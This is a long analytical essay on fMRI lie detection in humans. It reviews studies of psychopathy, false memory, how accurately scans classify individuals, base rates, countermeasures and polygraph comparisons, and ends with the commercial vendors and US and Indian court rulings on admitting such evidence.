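*Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making* reports brain scans of imprisoned men. Those with higher psychopathy scores had less anterior cingulate activity when making dishonest decisions, and they made those decisions faster. The lower activity statistically accounted for the link between psychopathy and speed. The researchers infer that such people feel relatively little conflict when they behave dishonestly. The more manipulative of Dupont and colleagues' card players showed a similar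 pattern.

A weak signal in these men may come from practice at lying, but they may also never have found lying hard. *Associations between psychopathic traits and brain activity during instructed false responding* (2017), a study of 16 people, starts from the observation that people with psychopathic traits have reduced activity in many of the regions that matter for lying. A general reduction could shrink the lie-minus-truth contrast even in someone who had hardly ever lied. To show that practice is responsible, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

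However, Johanson and colleagues note that a brain-scan study by Fullam and colleagues found no reduction in dorsolateral prefrontal activity. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* tested 52 violent offenders on the same kind of lie test that Van Bockstaele's students took. The offenders made nearly twice as many errors when lying as when telling the truth and were substantially slower, and the researchers found no robust link between psychopathic traits and these effects. So violent offenders still find it harder to lie than to tell the truth, at least when an experimenter tells them to lie. The study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so it cannot show whether lying is easier for offenders than for other people.

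Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The violent offenders lied on instruction, whereas the prisoners with low anterior cingulate activity decided for themselves whether to be dishonest. Perhaps psychopathy mainly reduces the conflict over that decision, and a person who has decided to lie still has to hold back the truth. Shao and Lee's result does not fit this explanation neatly, since training sped up lying itself.

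Antisocial personality disorder overlaps with psychopathy, but doctors diagnose it mainly from a long record of antisocial conduct. *Functional MRI analysis of deception among people with antisocial personality disorders* (2012), published in Chinese, describes scans of 32 criminals with the disorder as they lied or answered truthfully. Brain activity differed between lies and truths in the left anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, regions familiar from studies of ordinary volunteers. *A functional MRI study of deception among offenders with antisocial personality disorders* (2013) also describes 32 offenders and probably concerns the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

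Habitual liars, then, do not seem to use an entirely different part of the brain to lie. But all 32 men had the disorder, so the comparison cannot show whether their signal was weaker than other people's. It also cannot show how many of them a lie detector would have caught, because a region can stand out in the average of 32 scans without being useful for detecting lies in any one man.

On the emotion account, psychopathy should be a more serious problem still, because someone who feels little guilt has little emotional response to lose through habituation. Johanson and colleagues scanned people playing money games and found that psychopathic participants had less amygdala activity than others when the game was unfair rather than fair. That is consistent with a muted emotional response to wrongdoing, although reacting to an unfair offer is not the same as lying.

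### Lies the speaker thinks are justified

Very few brain-imaging studies bear on lies the speaker approves of, and the penny-jar researchers did not scan anyone telling selfless lies. The closest study in the tables of *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* is a 2016 experiment by Lelieveld and colleagues, in which 44 people judged lies that others had told. Justifiable and unjustifiable lies each produced six activation peaks compared with honest reports. This suggests that listeners can react to a lie they consider acceptable, but it does not show what happens in the brain of the person telling it.

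Vainapel, Shani and Shalvi (2021), in *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, suggest that people may experience justified lies differently from unjustified ones, and that the brain may code them differently too. In support, they cite experiments like those of Greene and Paxton and of Speer and colleagues, in which people could cheat for money in a brain scanner. As they describe these experiments, though, participants differed in how much they cheated, not in whether they had a justification, so the scans do not test the suggestion, plausible as it is.

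In an experiment that Vainapel and colleagues describe, participants rolled a die three times and were paid according to what they reported for the first roll. They lied more than people who rolled only once, and their reports suggested that they were giving the highest of their three numbers. Someone who rolls a two and then a six can report the six and feel almost honest. To test whether such an excuse changes brain activity during a lie, researchers could scan people who report a false six in both versions of the game, so that the words and the payment are the same and only the excuse differs.

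Even this would not perfectly isolate the effect of approval. A person who has just seen a six does not have to make one up, so the lie may take less effort whether or not it feels justified. A weaker prefrontal signal could therefore reflect the ready-made answer, and only a weaker emotional response would suggest that the excuse mattered. With lies that help someone else, the speaker may gain less, so any difference in the scan could come from the money.

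These experiments would also involve at most mild approval of the lie. A player who excuses a false die roll is in a very different position from someone who lies to protect a hidden family and would do it again, and the brain may not respond to both in the same way.

### Falsehoods the speaker believes

Researchers can produce sincere falsehoods with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure. People study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later often claim to remember a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". According to *True and False DRM Memories*, people feel that they actually remember the missing word and will even say which of two voices spoke it. They usually don't feel that they are answering untruthfully.

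In *Neural Correlates of True Memory, False Memory, and Deception* (2008), researchers scanned people who wrongly said "I know" to new words, either because they sincerely misremembered or because they were pretending. Pretending produced more activity in the left prefrontal cortex, while sincere mistakes produced more in the right anterior hippocampus, which is important for memory. The researchers concluded that fMRI can distinguish deception from false memory. But these are average differences, which do not establish that a scan could tell whether an individual witness's answer was a lie or a false memory.

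A later experiment did not find the difference. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen. False memories and instructed lies both produced more prefrontal activity than true memories and correct rejections of new words, but did not differ from each other. The researchers suggest that lying on request about a word list may be too easy, since studies of poker players have found stronger prefrontal activity when people chose to deceive an opponent. The light reaches only the surface of the brain, so the method could not have detected a difference in the hippocampus.

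If the later result is right, a detector that looks for prefrontal effort would flag an honest witness with a false memory as a liar. If the earlier result is right, the detector would clear her, but it would also clear a liar who had come to believe his own story. Van Bockstaele and colleagues mention people who have told the same lies so often that they believe them. An alternative is to scan for whether a memory is real, but *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that true and false memories engage largely overlapping networks. True memories sometimes produce more activity in sensory regions, as though the person were seeing or hearing the event again, but the evidence for this is mixed.

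## How accurately scans classify individual people

Most brain-scan studies of lying report averages over a group, but a detective needs to know whether one person is lying. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* points out that group results help to explain what the brain does during deception, while practical use depends on how well a scan identifies the individuals who are hiding something. Even a firmly established average difference can be little help in identifying them.

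Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers scan 25 people and calculate each person's lie-minus-truth contrast in a prefrontal region. The contrast averages 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between people. The standard error of the average is 1.5 ÷ √25 = 0.3, so t is 3.3, which is statistically significant. But if the contrasts follow a bell curve, only about 75% of people have a contrast above zero. In the other 25%, the region is more active when they tell the truth. Scanning 400 people would raise t to about 13, but the share with a contrast above zero would still be about 75%, because a larger sample reduces the uncertainty in the average, not the variation between people.

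Some of the measured variation between people is scanner noise, which researchers can reduce by recording more lies from each person. The rest reflects real differences that more scanning cannot remove.

### Single answers

Judging whether one particular answer was a lie is the hardest task, because the examiner has only a single noisy measurement. Langleben and colleagues (2005) correctly classified 78% of individual answers as instructed lies or truths using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Davatzikos and colleagues (2005) reached 88% on the same data with a machine-learning method that can detect more complicated patterns.

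The data had the rare-button problem, because participants pressed the button for truthful answers much less often than the button for lies. A classifier could have scored well just by recognising the rare button press, and the improvement from 78% to 88% may mean only that the second method was better at recognising it.

Single lies were much harder to classify in Lee and colleagues' money game. Their AUROC of 0.566 corresponds to about 55% accuracy if half the answers are lies and the scores follow bell curves. Their participants chose when to lie, so the buttons weren't the only difference between the tasks, but 55% is probably a better guide than 88% to how accurately a scan can classify one answer.

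### One person's lies against the same person's truths

To reduce noise, researchers pool each person's answers and check whether lies produced more brain activity than truthful answers. Some count the voxels that pass a threshold in chosen regions, and others train a classifier. Published accuracies for individuals range from 69% to 100%.

The same laboratory can get quite different results from one sample to the next. Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009) report in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* that an earlier study detected deception in at least 90% of participants in two separate groups. But when Kozel's laboratory reused its theft task, in which each person stole either a ring or a watch, as the first stage of another experiment, the scans correctly classified only 25 of 36 people (69%). Guessing between the two items would have got about 18 right.

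Pooling also has drawbacks. Langleben and Moriarty write in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (2012) that designs tracking the response to individual questions have to repeat each type of question up to a dozen times, which gives the liar practice. A verdict on pooled answers does not show which of them were false.

Better algorithms do not remove the attention and memory confounds either, because a machine-learning classifier can pick up whatever makes the stolen ring special, just as a voxel count can.

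### Testing innocent people

These accuracies also come only from people who lied. When researchers already know that someone lied about either a ring or a watch, the scan only has to show which one, but with a real suspect it has to show whether the person lied at all.

In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*, Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2008) kept only the 25 people whom the ring-or-watch scans had classified correctly. Some then committed a pretend act of sabotage, and everyone denied it in the scanner. The scans flagged everyone who had committed the sabotage (100% sensitivity), but also 10 of the 15 people who had not (33% specificity).

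Because of the pre-selection, even these figures overstate the method's accuracy. An examiner following the same procedure would have to turn away about three people in ten because the method failed on them at the first stage.

The experiment was also small, with 15 innocent people and at most ten saboteurs. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 69%, and clearing 5 of the 15 innocent people is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 12% to 62%. If the scans had flagged 20 of the 25 people at random, they would have caught all ten saboteurs about 6% of the time. The experiment is therefore not firm evidence that the scans could tell the two groups apart.

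Innocent people might have looked like liars because they presumably knew which questions were about the sabotage, and an accusation may draw attention whether or not it is true. Similarly, a question about espionage can upset an innocent weapons scientist during a polygraph.

A test with 100% sensitivity flags every liar, so anyone it doesn't flag must be telling the truth. Langleben and Moriarty note that the results could support using the scan to clear people in this way. But that depends on the true sensitivity being close to 100%. Suppose it is 70%, which is consistent with the data, and the examiner tests 100 liars and 100 honest people. The scan would then clear 30 of the liars and 33 of the honest people, so being cleared would be almost no evidence of honesty.

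### Base rates

Under Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged person is lying depends partly on the base rate of lying among the people tested, so it cannot be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone, even if both are measured precisely.

Suppose an employer gives the mock-sabotage test to 101 people, of whom one is lying. The test flags the liar and 67 of the 100 honest people. Only 1 of the 68 flagged people, about 1.5%, is lying.

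If 100 liars and 100 honest people take the test, it flags all 100 liars and 67 of the honest people. About 60% of the 167 people flagged are therefore lying.

Liars are 1.5 times as likely as honest people to be flagged (100% ÷ 67%), so a flag multiplies the odds of lying by 1.5. Odds of 1 to 100 become 1.5 to 100, a probability of about 1.5%, and even odds become 3 to 2, or 60%. The scan is equally informative in both cases, and almost all of the difference between the two probabilities comes from the starting odds.

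Much better tests have the same problem. Langleben and Moriarty give the example of a hormone test for depression with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They also cite a meta-analysis for the US Department of Defense that put the polygraph's sensitivity at 59% and specificity at 92%. The table applies Bayes' rule to all three tests.

| Test | Share of flags that are correct if half the people tested have the condition | If one in ten does | If one in a hundred does |
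|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-sabotage scans, Kozel and colleagues | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Polygraph, Department of Defense meta-analysis | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| Hormone test for depression | 93% | 61% | 12% |

(For the hormone test at one in ten, Langleben and Moriarty give 63%, slightly more than Bayes' rule does.)

Some researchers conclude that neither fMRI nor any other lie detector is likely ever to be accurate enough to screen large groups of mostly innocent people. If one person in a hundred is lying and the test catches every liar, at least half its flags will be correct only if it flags no more than about 1% of the honest people. To show that the false-positive rate is that low, researchers would have to scan about 300 honest people without flagging any of them, whereas Kozel's experiment had 15.

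Langleben and Moriarty are more hopeful about criminal investigations, where a larger share of those tested are lying. This is reasonable, but nobody knows exactly how large that share is, and it depends on how the police choose their suspects. Someone tested because they alone had a motive and no alibi is much more likely to be lying than someone tested because they were in the building.

### Scans against the polygraph

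A weak test may still be worth using if it beats the current one. Langleben and six colleagues (2016) compared fMRI with the polygraph in 28 people, whose average age was 24. Each participant hid one of six numbers, as the three women in Hakun and colleagues' experiment had. Langleben's participants all took both tests, two hours apart, and about half took the polygraph first.

Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years of experience, studied the charts and named the number they thought each person was hiding. Three neuroscientists, who had never worked on deception and had 15 minutes of training, did the same with printed brain images. None of the six knew the numbers, though one of the examiners had also run the polygraph sessions.

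A guess would be right one time in six. On average, the polygraph experts were right about 70% of the time, and the neuroscientists, who used fMRI, were right 87% of the time. At least two of the three polygraph experts named the right number for 20 of the 28 participants (71%), and at least two of the three neuroscientists did so for 24 (86%). All three experts were right for 17 participants with the polygraph and 23 with fMRI. The researchers concluded that fMRI was significantly more likely to detect the lie.

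The results for individual participants give less reason for confidence. Going by the experts' majority judgment, both methods were right about 17 people and wrong about one. Only fMRI was right about seven others, and only the polygraph was right about three. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

The published p value, below 0.001, comes from comparing all 168 ratings. Three experts who look at the same chart tend to make the same mistake, so their ratings are not three independent pieces of evidence. The paper gives a ratio of 2.81 between the two groups' odds of being right, and a confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.5, apparently for that ratio. Even if all 168 ratings were independent, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 6.2. The scans may well be better on this task, but 28 people are too few to be sure.

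The researchers also report specificities of 94% for the polygraph experts and 97 to 98% for the neuroscientists. These figures can't be compared with the 33% in the mock-sabotage experiment, because specificity here is the share of wrong numbers that an expert did not pick. Each expert picked only one number per person, so random guessing would give a specificity of 83%. Because everyone in the experiment was hiding a number, the results cannot show how often either method would accuse an innocent person, as Langleben and colleagues acknowledge.

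The task may have favoured the scanner, because the polygraph relies on bodily arousal and the participants risked nothing if an expert found their number. The researchers raise this possibility, but reply that fear produces a recognisable pattern in the brain, which might help fMRI to separate fear from deception when the stakes are higher, though this remains to be tested. Examiners normally use the number task as a demonstration before the polygraph examination, so even if fMRI clearly outperformed the polygraph on it, that would not show that fMRI does better when the questions are about a crime. No Lie MRI helped to fund the study, along with the US Army Research Office and the University of Pennsylvania.

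The two methods seemed to make different mistakes. In the 17 cases where a majority of each group of experts named the same number, it was always the right one. Langleben and colleagues suggest that using both tests might reduce false accusations. However, the combined rule gave no answer for the other 11 people, and 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The rule could go wrong only if both groups chose the same wrong number, and both groups were wrong about only one participant. An earlier study that recorded brain activity and skin conductance at the same time found no gain from combining them, though the researchers suspect that its questions came too quickly for the skin response to settle in between.

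### Countermeasures

The people in these experiments mostly did as they were told, but a guilty suspect has a strong reason to try to beat the test. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fMRI detected deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy when they cooperated. Accuracy fell to 33% when participants used a covert technique to make some of the irrelevant items stand out too.

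That technique left traces in the part of the brain that controls movement, so an examiner might have been able to spot it. In 2019, Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues tested a purely mental countermeasure in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*. They analysed scans of 20 students at the University of Padua, who saw the digits 3 to 8 repeatedly. In the first part of the session, none of the digits was secret. In the second, each student hid knowledge of one digit. In the third, they hid it while using the countermeasure, which aimed to make the secret digit less noticeable and the others more so.

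The researchers measured how much more strongly seven brain regions responded to the secret digit than to the irrelevant ones. They took the regions from the 2011 experiment instead of choosing them to suit the new data. Averaged over the regions, this difference separated the scans of students with a secret from those without one with an AUROC of 0.86. With the countermeasure, the AUROC fell to 0.71. Each region could separate the two conditions on its own when students cooperated, but only three could with the countermeasure.

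The test's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.36 to 0.21, a loss of about two fifths. Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques* describes this as a loss of accuracy of about 20%, which understates the effect. The students were also beginners who had practiced only briefly in the scanner.

An examiner might not have noticed the countermeasure from the students' response times or error rates, since neither changed significantly. The students took 554 milliseconds on average to respond with the countermeasure and 538 without it.

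Classifiers that used the whole brain did not become significantly less accurate, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that such methods may be more robust. But these classifiers were not very accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall, and an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a moderate decline. Concealing a memory can also defeat classifiers that use whole patterns of activity. Hsu and colleagues describe work by Uncapher and colleagues (2015), whose classifier could tell from scans whether someone recognised a face. When participants tried to disguise their recognition, its accuracy fell to chance.

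In Hsu's experiment, the extra response to the secret digit was about the same in the last two blocks of the second part as in the first two, although by the end each student had seen the digit 24 times. This is encouraging for the concealed information test, which would have become less accurate during the session if the response had habituated. But seeing a digit 24 times in one session is quite different from living with a secret for weeks.

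People try to beat every lie detector, so whether countermeasures rule out fMRI depends on how easily people can learn them and whether examiners can spot them, not just on their existence. The evidence so far suggests that some are easy to learn and that the mental ones are hard to spot.

### Are clinical trials the answer?

Rustad and Brennen's *Castles in the Sky?* (2026) reviews about 20 years of research and concludes that fMRI is not suited for lie detection. It cites doubts about the reliability of fMRI itself, the difficulty of moving from group results to a specific lie by a specific person, the ease with which an uncooperative person can use countermeasures, and the accuracy achieved so far.

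In 2012, Langleben and Moriarty also found the published evidence too weak for practical use in court, but they concluded that governments should pay for proper clinical trials. Langleben, a psychiatrist, ran some of the first scans of lying, and Moriarty is a law professor. In drug-development terms, they placed fMRI lie detection between Phase I, the first small tests on people, and Phase II. The companies selling it could not afford further trials.

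Langleben and Moriarty propose a series of studies, each with perhaps 30 to 100 participants. Some would use the same lying task on people who differ, for example in age or medical condition, while others would change what the same people stood to gain or lose. The studies would also mix a few liars into a much larger number of honest people, so researchers could count false accusations directly. Langleben and Moriarty expect the programme to involve hundreds of people and cost millions of dollars, far less than an average Phase III drug trial.

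They also argue that such trials can begin before scientists know whether any brain pattern is specific to lying, since doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

Their proposal answers one of the review's objections well. We don't know how accurate scans are for individuals, largely because few researchers have tested innocent people, and trials would change that. Trials would also show whether the results hold for people other than the healthy young adults most studies recruit. They may not, because many offenders with antisocial personality disorder did not show the usual prefrontal pattern when they lied on instruction.

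Countermeasures are a harder problem for the medical model. Liars have a strong motive to fool a lie detector, whereas depressed patients do not usually try to fool a hormone test. A trial could measure how accurate the scan is when people use known countermeasures, but its error rates would be out of date once people found a better one. Trials also cannot fully reproduce the real stakes, because ethics committees would not let researchers threaten volunteers with prison. Langleben and Moriarty admit that the ethics would be difficult.

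The disagreement is therefore less about whether the police should use fMRI now than about whether it is worth paying to find out if they ever should. Hakun, Ruparel, Langleben and colleagues (2008) were already looking ahead to clinical trials in *Towards clinical trials of lie detection with fMRI*. Eighteen years later, Rustad and Brennen still list the step from group results to individual ones as an obstacle.

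A sensible compromise would be to test countermeasures first, since they are the objection most likely to rule out brain-based lie detection. Researchers could teach them to a hundred volunteers and see whether any method of analysis still detects the volunteers' lies. If none does, there is little point in spending millions to learn how accurately scans classify people who cooperate.

*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* suggests that interrogators might use fMRI only in special cases. That would raise the base rate of guilt among those scanned, since the police would presumably scan only people they already had good reason to suspect. But guilty people under such suspicion would also have the most to gain from learning a countermeasure beforehand.

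## Brain-scan lie detection in companies and courts

Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. By 2008, researchers had published only 13 fMRI studies of lying. The largest had 31 participants, and only three studies had tried to tell lies from truths in individual participants. Magistrate Judge Tu Pham gives these figures in the *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, written after a defendant offered a Cephos scan as evidence.

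### What the companies sold

No Lie MRI licensed its method from Langleben's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the National Academies, the method seems to rest ultimately on the responses of four healthy, right-handed male undergraduates. The company recommended its scans for fighting insurance fraud, raising public trust in political leaders and "risk reduction in dating".

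Steven Laken, who had trained in cell biology, founded Cephos in 2004. The company licensed its lie-detection method from Kozel's laboratory, and also sold DNA analysis and detective services. Its website called its lie detection "unbiased and scientifically validated". But in 2008, Kozel and another of the company's scientific advisers wrote with a colleague that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". Laken co-wrote the mock-sabotage study, in which the scans flagged 10 of 15 innocent people.

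Cephos stopped offering the scans sometime after 2012 and now seems to work only in DNA forensics. No Lie MRI appears to have renamed itself Truthful Brain Corporation, and it is unclear whether the company is still active.

### How American courts judge scientific evidence

American courts apply one of two main tests, depending on the jurisdiction, before they let a jury hear scientific evidence.

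Under the Frye test, named after a 1923 decision that excluded a lie detector based on blood pressure, courts admit a method only if specialists in the field generally accept it. New York's version also requires the expert's subject to be beyond the knowledge of ordinary jurors.

Under the Daubert test, which the Supreme Court set for federal courts in 1993, the judge must decide whether the method is reliable. The judge considers whether scientists have tested the method and published the results in peer-reviewed journals, how often it is wrong, whether fixed standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it.

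Even if evidence passes, a judge can exclude it under Federal Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### A witness in an employment dispute

Cynette Wilson worked at an investment bank through a temporary employment agency, Corestaff. She complained that a bank employee had faxed a nude photograph to her workstation, and later sued Corestaff for retaliating against her. Ronald Armstrong was the only witness who could say that a Corestaff employee had told him not to give her assignments because of the complaint. Cephos scanned him, and Wilson wanted Laken to testify that Armstrong was, "to a very high probability", telling the truth.

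In *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P.* (2010), Judge Robert Miller refused to admit brain-scan evidence, without holding a hearing on the science. He ruled that jurors decide whether to believe a witness and don't need an expert for that. He quoted an earlier New York decision, which warned that if experts disagreed about a witness's honesty, jurors would first have to decide which expert to believe. He added that even a cursory look at the literature showed that scientists did not accept the method as reliable.

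Miller's main reason would also exclude a perfect lie detector, so better experiments would not have helped Wilson. Meixner's *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* (2012) lists this rule about credibility as one of the two main reasons courts have hesitated to admit brain-based tests.

### Three scans of one defendant

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of causing about $3 million in fraudulent bills to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. They said he had replaced the psychiatrists' billing codes with one that paid more and had charged separately for a test that should have been part of a routine visit. Semrau replied that the codes were confusing and that he had followed the insurers' guidance. His lawyer offered a Cephos scan to show that he was telling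 the truth when he said he had acted in good faith.

Laken planned one scan for each accusation. He and Semrau's lawyer wrote the questions about the case, and the prosecution did not know about the test. In the scanner, Semrau saw an instruction to lie or tell the truth when answering each question. The idea was presumably that when instructed to tell the truth, an innocent man would appear honest, while a guilty man would appear to be lying because his denials were false.

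Both scans took place on 30 December 2009, starting at about six in the morning. Semrau said he was somewhat tired after the first, and after the second he said that the questions were long and hard to read in time. Laken analysed the data five days later and found Semrau "not deceptive" about the billing codes but "being deceptive" about the separate charges.

Laken thought fatigue might have affected the second scan. He shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again on those charges at 7 p.m. on 12 January. This time he found no deception and concluded that Semrau was telling the truth about both accusations.

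Fatigue may well have affected the second scan, but Laken treated it as a reason to repeat the test only after he had seen the result. The failed scan was sound by his own checks, since Semrau had answered enough questions, responded correctly and kept still. Pham noted that none of the studies Laken cited had retested someone who failed, and wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. *Brain Imaging and Courtroom Deception* (Dresser, 2010) calls the decision to retest "ad hoc (and rather suspicious)".

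Retesting changes a test's error rates. Laken's report described a result like the third one as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person", but the mock-sabotage data are compatible with a test that misses 30% of liars. If a liar who fails such a test can take it again, and the two results are independent, the chance that he passes at least once is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

A third attempt raises it to 66%. The published error rates do not apply to the test the person actually took unless a rule fixed in advance sets when to retest and how to combine conflicting results.

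Laken also argued for ignoring the failure on statistical grounds, reporting that when someone who claims to be truthful fails the test, the result is right only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a biostatistician who testified for the prosecution, called this mathematically wrong. The 6% was a specificity, the share of truthful people who pass the test, and that alone is not enough to calculate the chance that someone who fails is lying.

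Laken could have made a better argument from the test's false positive rate. According to Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases*, expert testimony in the case described "a huge false positive problem", in which the scans flagged 60 to 70% of truth-tellers as lying. If that is right, one failed scan is weak evidence of lying. But if an examiner can dismiss any failed scan for this reason, the test can only help the person taking it.

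Pham recommended excluding the scans. Applying Daubert, he accepted that researchers had tested the method to some extent and published their results. But he found that its error rate outside the laboratory was unknown, that no standards controlled its use, and that scientists had not accepted it. Semrau was 63, and Laken admitted that nobody knew how well the test worked at that age.

Pham also recommended exclusion under Rule 403. Semrau had risked nothing, since Laken testified that nobody would have released an unfavourable result. Laken also could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that he was truthful "overall". Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) reported that the federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012 under both Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, and Rule 403.

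Even an accurate scan would have left open the main question of what Semrau was thinking when the bills went out. He took the test six to eight years after the events, and had practised answering the questions on a computer until Laken was satisfied. By then he might sincerely have believed that he had acted in good faith. Laken said that he was offering no opinion on Semrau's state of mind at the time of the alleged crime.

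### A murder trial in Maryland

In 2012, when Maryland was retrying Gary Smith for second-degree murder, he offered a No Lie MRI scan as evidence that his account was true. Judge Eric Johnson held three days of hearings. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a 2011 countermeasure experiment by Ganis and colleagues featured prominently in the hearings. In that experiment, tiny finger and toe movements made the scans far less accurate.

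Johnson excluded the scan under Frye. "These are brilliant people, and they don't agree," he said of the experts. Their disagreement was enough to exclude it, so he did not have to decide who was right.

In all three cases, the scan supported the side that offered it. That is to be expected if people commission scans privately and show only the ones they pass, so these cases provide very little evidence about how often the scans find deception.

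### Since 2012

The National Academies know of no court that has admitted fMRI lie detection, and found no reported attempt to introduce it since 2012. Laken testified that someone had presented such evidence in a South Carolina case after a conviction, but Pham could not tell how the court had used it. In 2009, a party to a child custody case in San Diego asked to introduce a No Lie MRI report and then withdrew the request. *Off-Label Neuroimaging* (Moriarty, 2026) also describes the attempts to use fMRI lie detection in court as unsuccessful.

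Courts still deal with other kinds of brain scan. In *Commonwealth v. Chism* (2025), a murder case, the defence used a structural scan to argue that a 14-year-old could not tell right from wrong. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court relied on a consensus report that called it "problematic" to use scans to infer someone's state of mind during a past crime. Brain-based lie detection avoids part of this difficulty because the examiner scans the person while asking about the past, but the scan measures what the person believes now.

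The National Academies point out that police and prosecutors use the polygraph in investigations even though it is generally inadmissible, and could use brain scans in the same way. The lack of court cases therefore doesn't show that brain scans are not used. However, investigators could not keep a suspect in an MRI scanner for an hour without the suspect knowing, and a suspect who refuses to cooperate can ruin the scan.

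### Brain tests in Indian investigations

Police have made more use of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and is much cheaper than fMRI. The best-known EEG test measures the P300, a brain wave whose size changes when a person recognises something. It is a form of concealed information test, so rehearsing a false story should not by itself defeat it. India has used P300 tests since 2003, and Singapore's police bought the technology in 2013.

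India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that investigators may not force anyone to take a brain test, a polygraph or a "truth serum" interview, because compulsion violates the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. People may volunteer, with safeguards. The results of a voluntary test are still not evidence in themselves, because the person has no conscious control over the responses, but courts can admit material that the police find with the test's help.

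The ruling therefore doesn't depend on how accurate the tests are. Even under the ruling, a false result can send the police after the wrong person.

### Why real cases cannot supply an error rate

Pham counted the unknown real-world error rate against Cephos, and the company could not have determined that rate by scanning more clients. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which of the people tested were lying. Laboratory researchers know this because they told the participants what to do. In a court case, the two sides usually disagree about whether the person is lying.

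A verdict is a poor substitute for knowing whether someone lied during a scan. Judge Jane Stranch's opinion for the appeal court records that Semrau was appealing against his conviction on three counts of healthcare fraud. To treat that conviction as evidence that the scan was wrong, we would have to assume that the jury was right, although the scan was meant to improve on the jury's judgement. Even if the jury was right, Semrau may have answered many of the questions truthfully.

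Confessions are a biased check on the test's accuracy. Laken testified about a man who took the test with 20 questions his partner had written. The scan indicated deception, she confronted him, and he admitted to lying on one question. But people seldom confront someone who has passed, so confessions can show that the test caught a liar but rarely reveal the liars it missed.

Suppose a company tests 100 liars and 100 honest people, and the scan flags 60 of the liars and 40 of the honest people. Half of the flagged liars confess, and nobody else does. The company then knows the truth in only those 30 cases, and the scan was right in all of them, although its accuracy across all 200 people is 60%.

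Some real cases come with independent proof, such as a document that turns up later. Kozel and two colleagues wrote in 2008 that tests on such cases would be ideal, but that it might be hard to collect enough of them. Pham wrote that courts might one day admit the method without a real-world error rate if it had more testing, better standards and scientists' acceptance.

### Should courts accept weaker evidence than scientists do?

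In *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that the scientific critics of fMRI lie detection were mostly right about the science but wrong to assume that this settled the matter for courts. In *Fred Schauer* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff cites the article as an example of Schauer's originality.

A scientist without a good method can leave a question unanswered, but a court has to reach a verdict. If the judge excludes a flawed scan, the jurors will judge the witness by his manner and his story, which people do badly. Schauer concluded that excluding weak science can make verdicts less accurate, because jurors then rely more on their own impressions, which are even less reliable. This is a good objection to the ruling in *Wilson*, where Miller left credibility to the jurors without considering how well they judge it.

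Schauer also argued that the necessary accuracy depends on how the evidence is used. In a talk described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, he took 60% as a conservative estimate of the scans' accuracy. He thought this was far too low to convict someone on a scan alone, but enough to create reasonable doubt when a defendant offered the scan to prove innocence.

The second half of that claim is too strong. If a test is right 60% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, a truthful result divides the odds of guilt by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%). That matters only to jurors who already had serious doubts. Jurors who thought guilt 50% likely would now think it 40% likely, but jurors who were 95% sure, at odds of 19 to 1, would still be about 93% sure.

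A passed brain scan is weaker evidence if the defendant can repeat the test and hide his failures. Courts could reduce this problem by admitting only tests for which both sides had agreed on the rules beforehand and had agreed to disclose the results.

Moriarty, who had earlier joined Langleben in calling for clinical trials, favours a stricter standard than Schauer's and argues that courts should require proof that a lie detector works in the real world. She also notes that a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made it clearer that the side offering an expert must first persuade the judge that the method is more likely than not to be reliable. Judges should not leave that question to the jury.

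Moriarty uses another technique to show how weak evidence can spread between courts. Diffusion tensor imaging maps the brain's white matter, and doctors have not yet adopted it for diagnosing brain injuries. In 2017, a federal judge in Florida admitted it as evidence of such an injury, citing nearly 3,500 published papers, of which 83 concerned that use. Another court adopted the judge's analysis in 2023. Moriarty thinks judges often follow earlier rulings because they lack the time and training to assess the science afresh. If one court admitted an fMRI lie test as slightly better than nothing, many others might therefore do the same.

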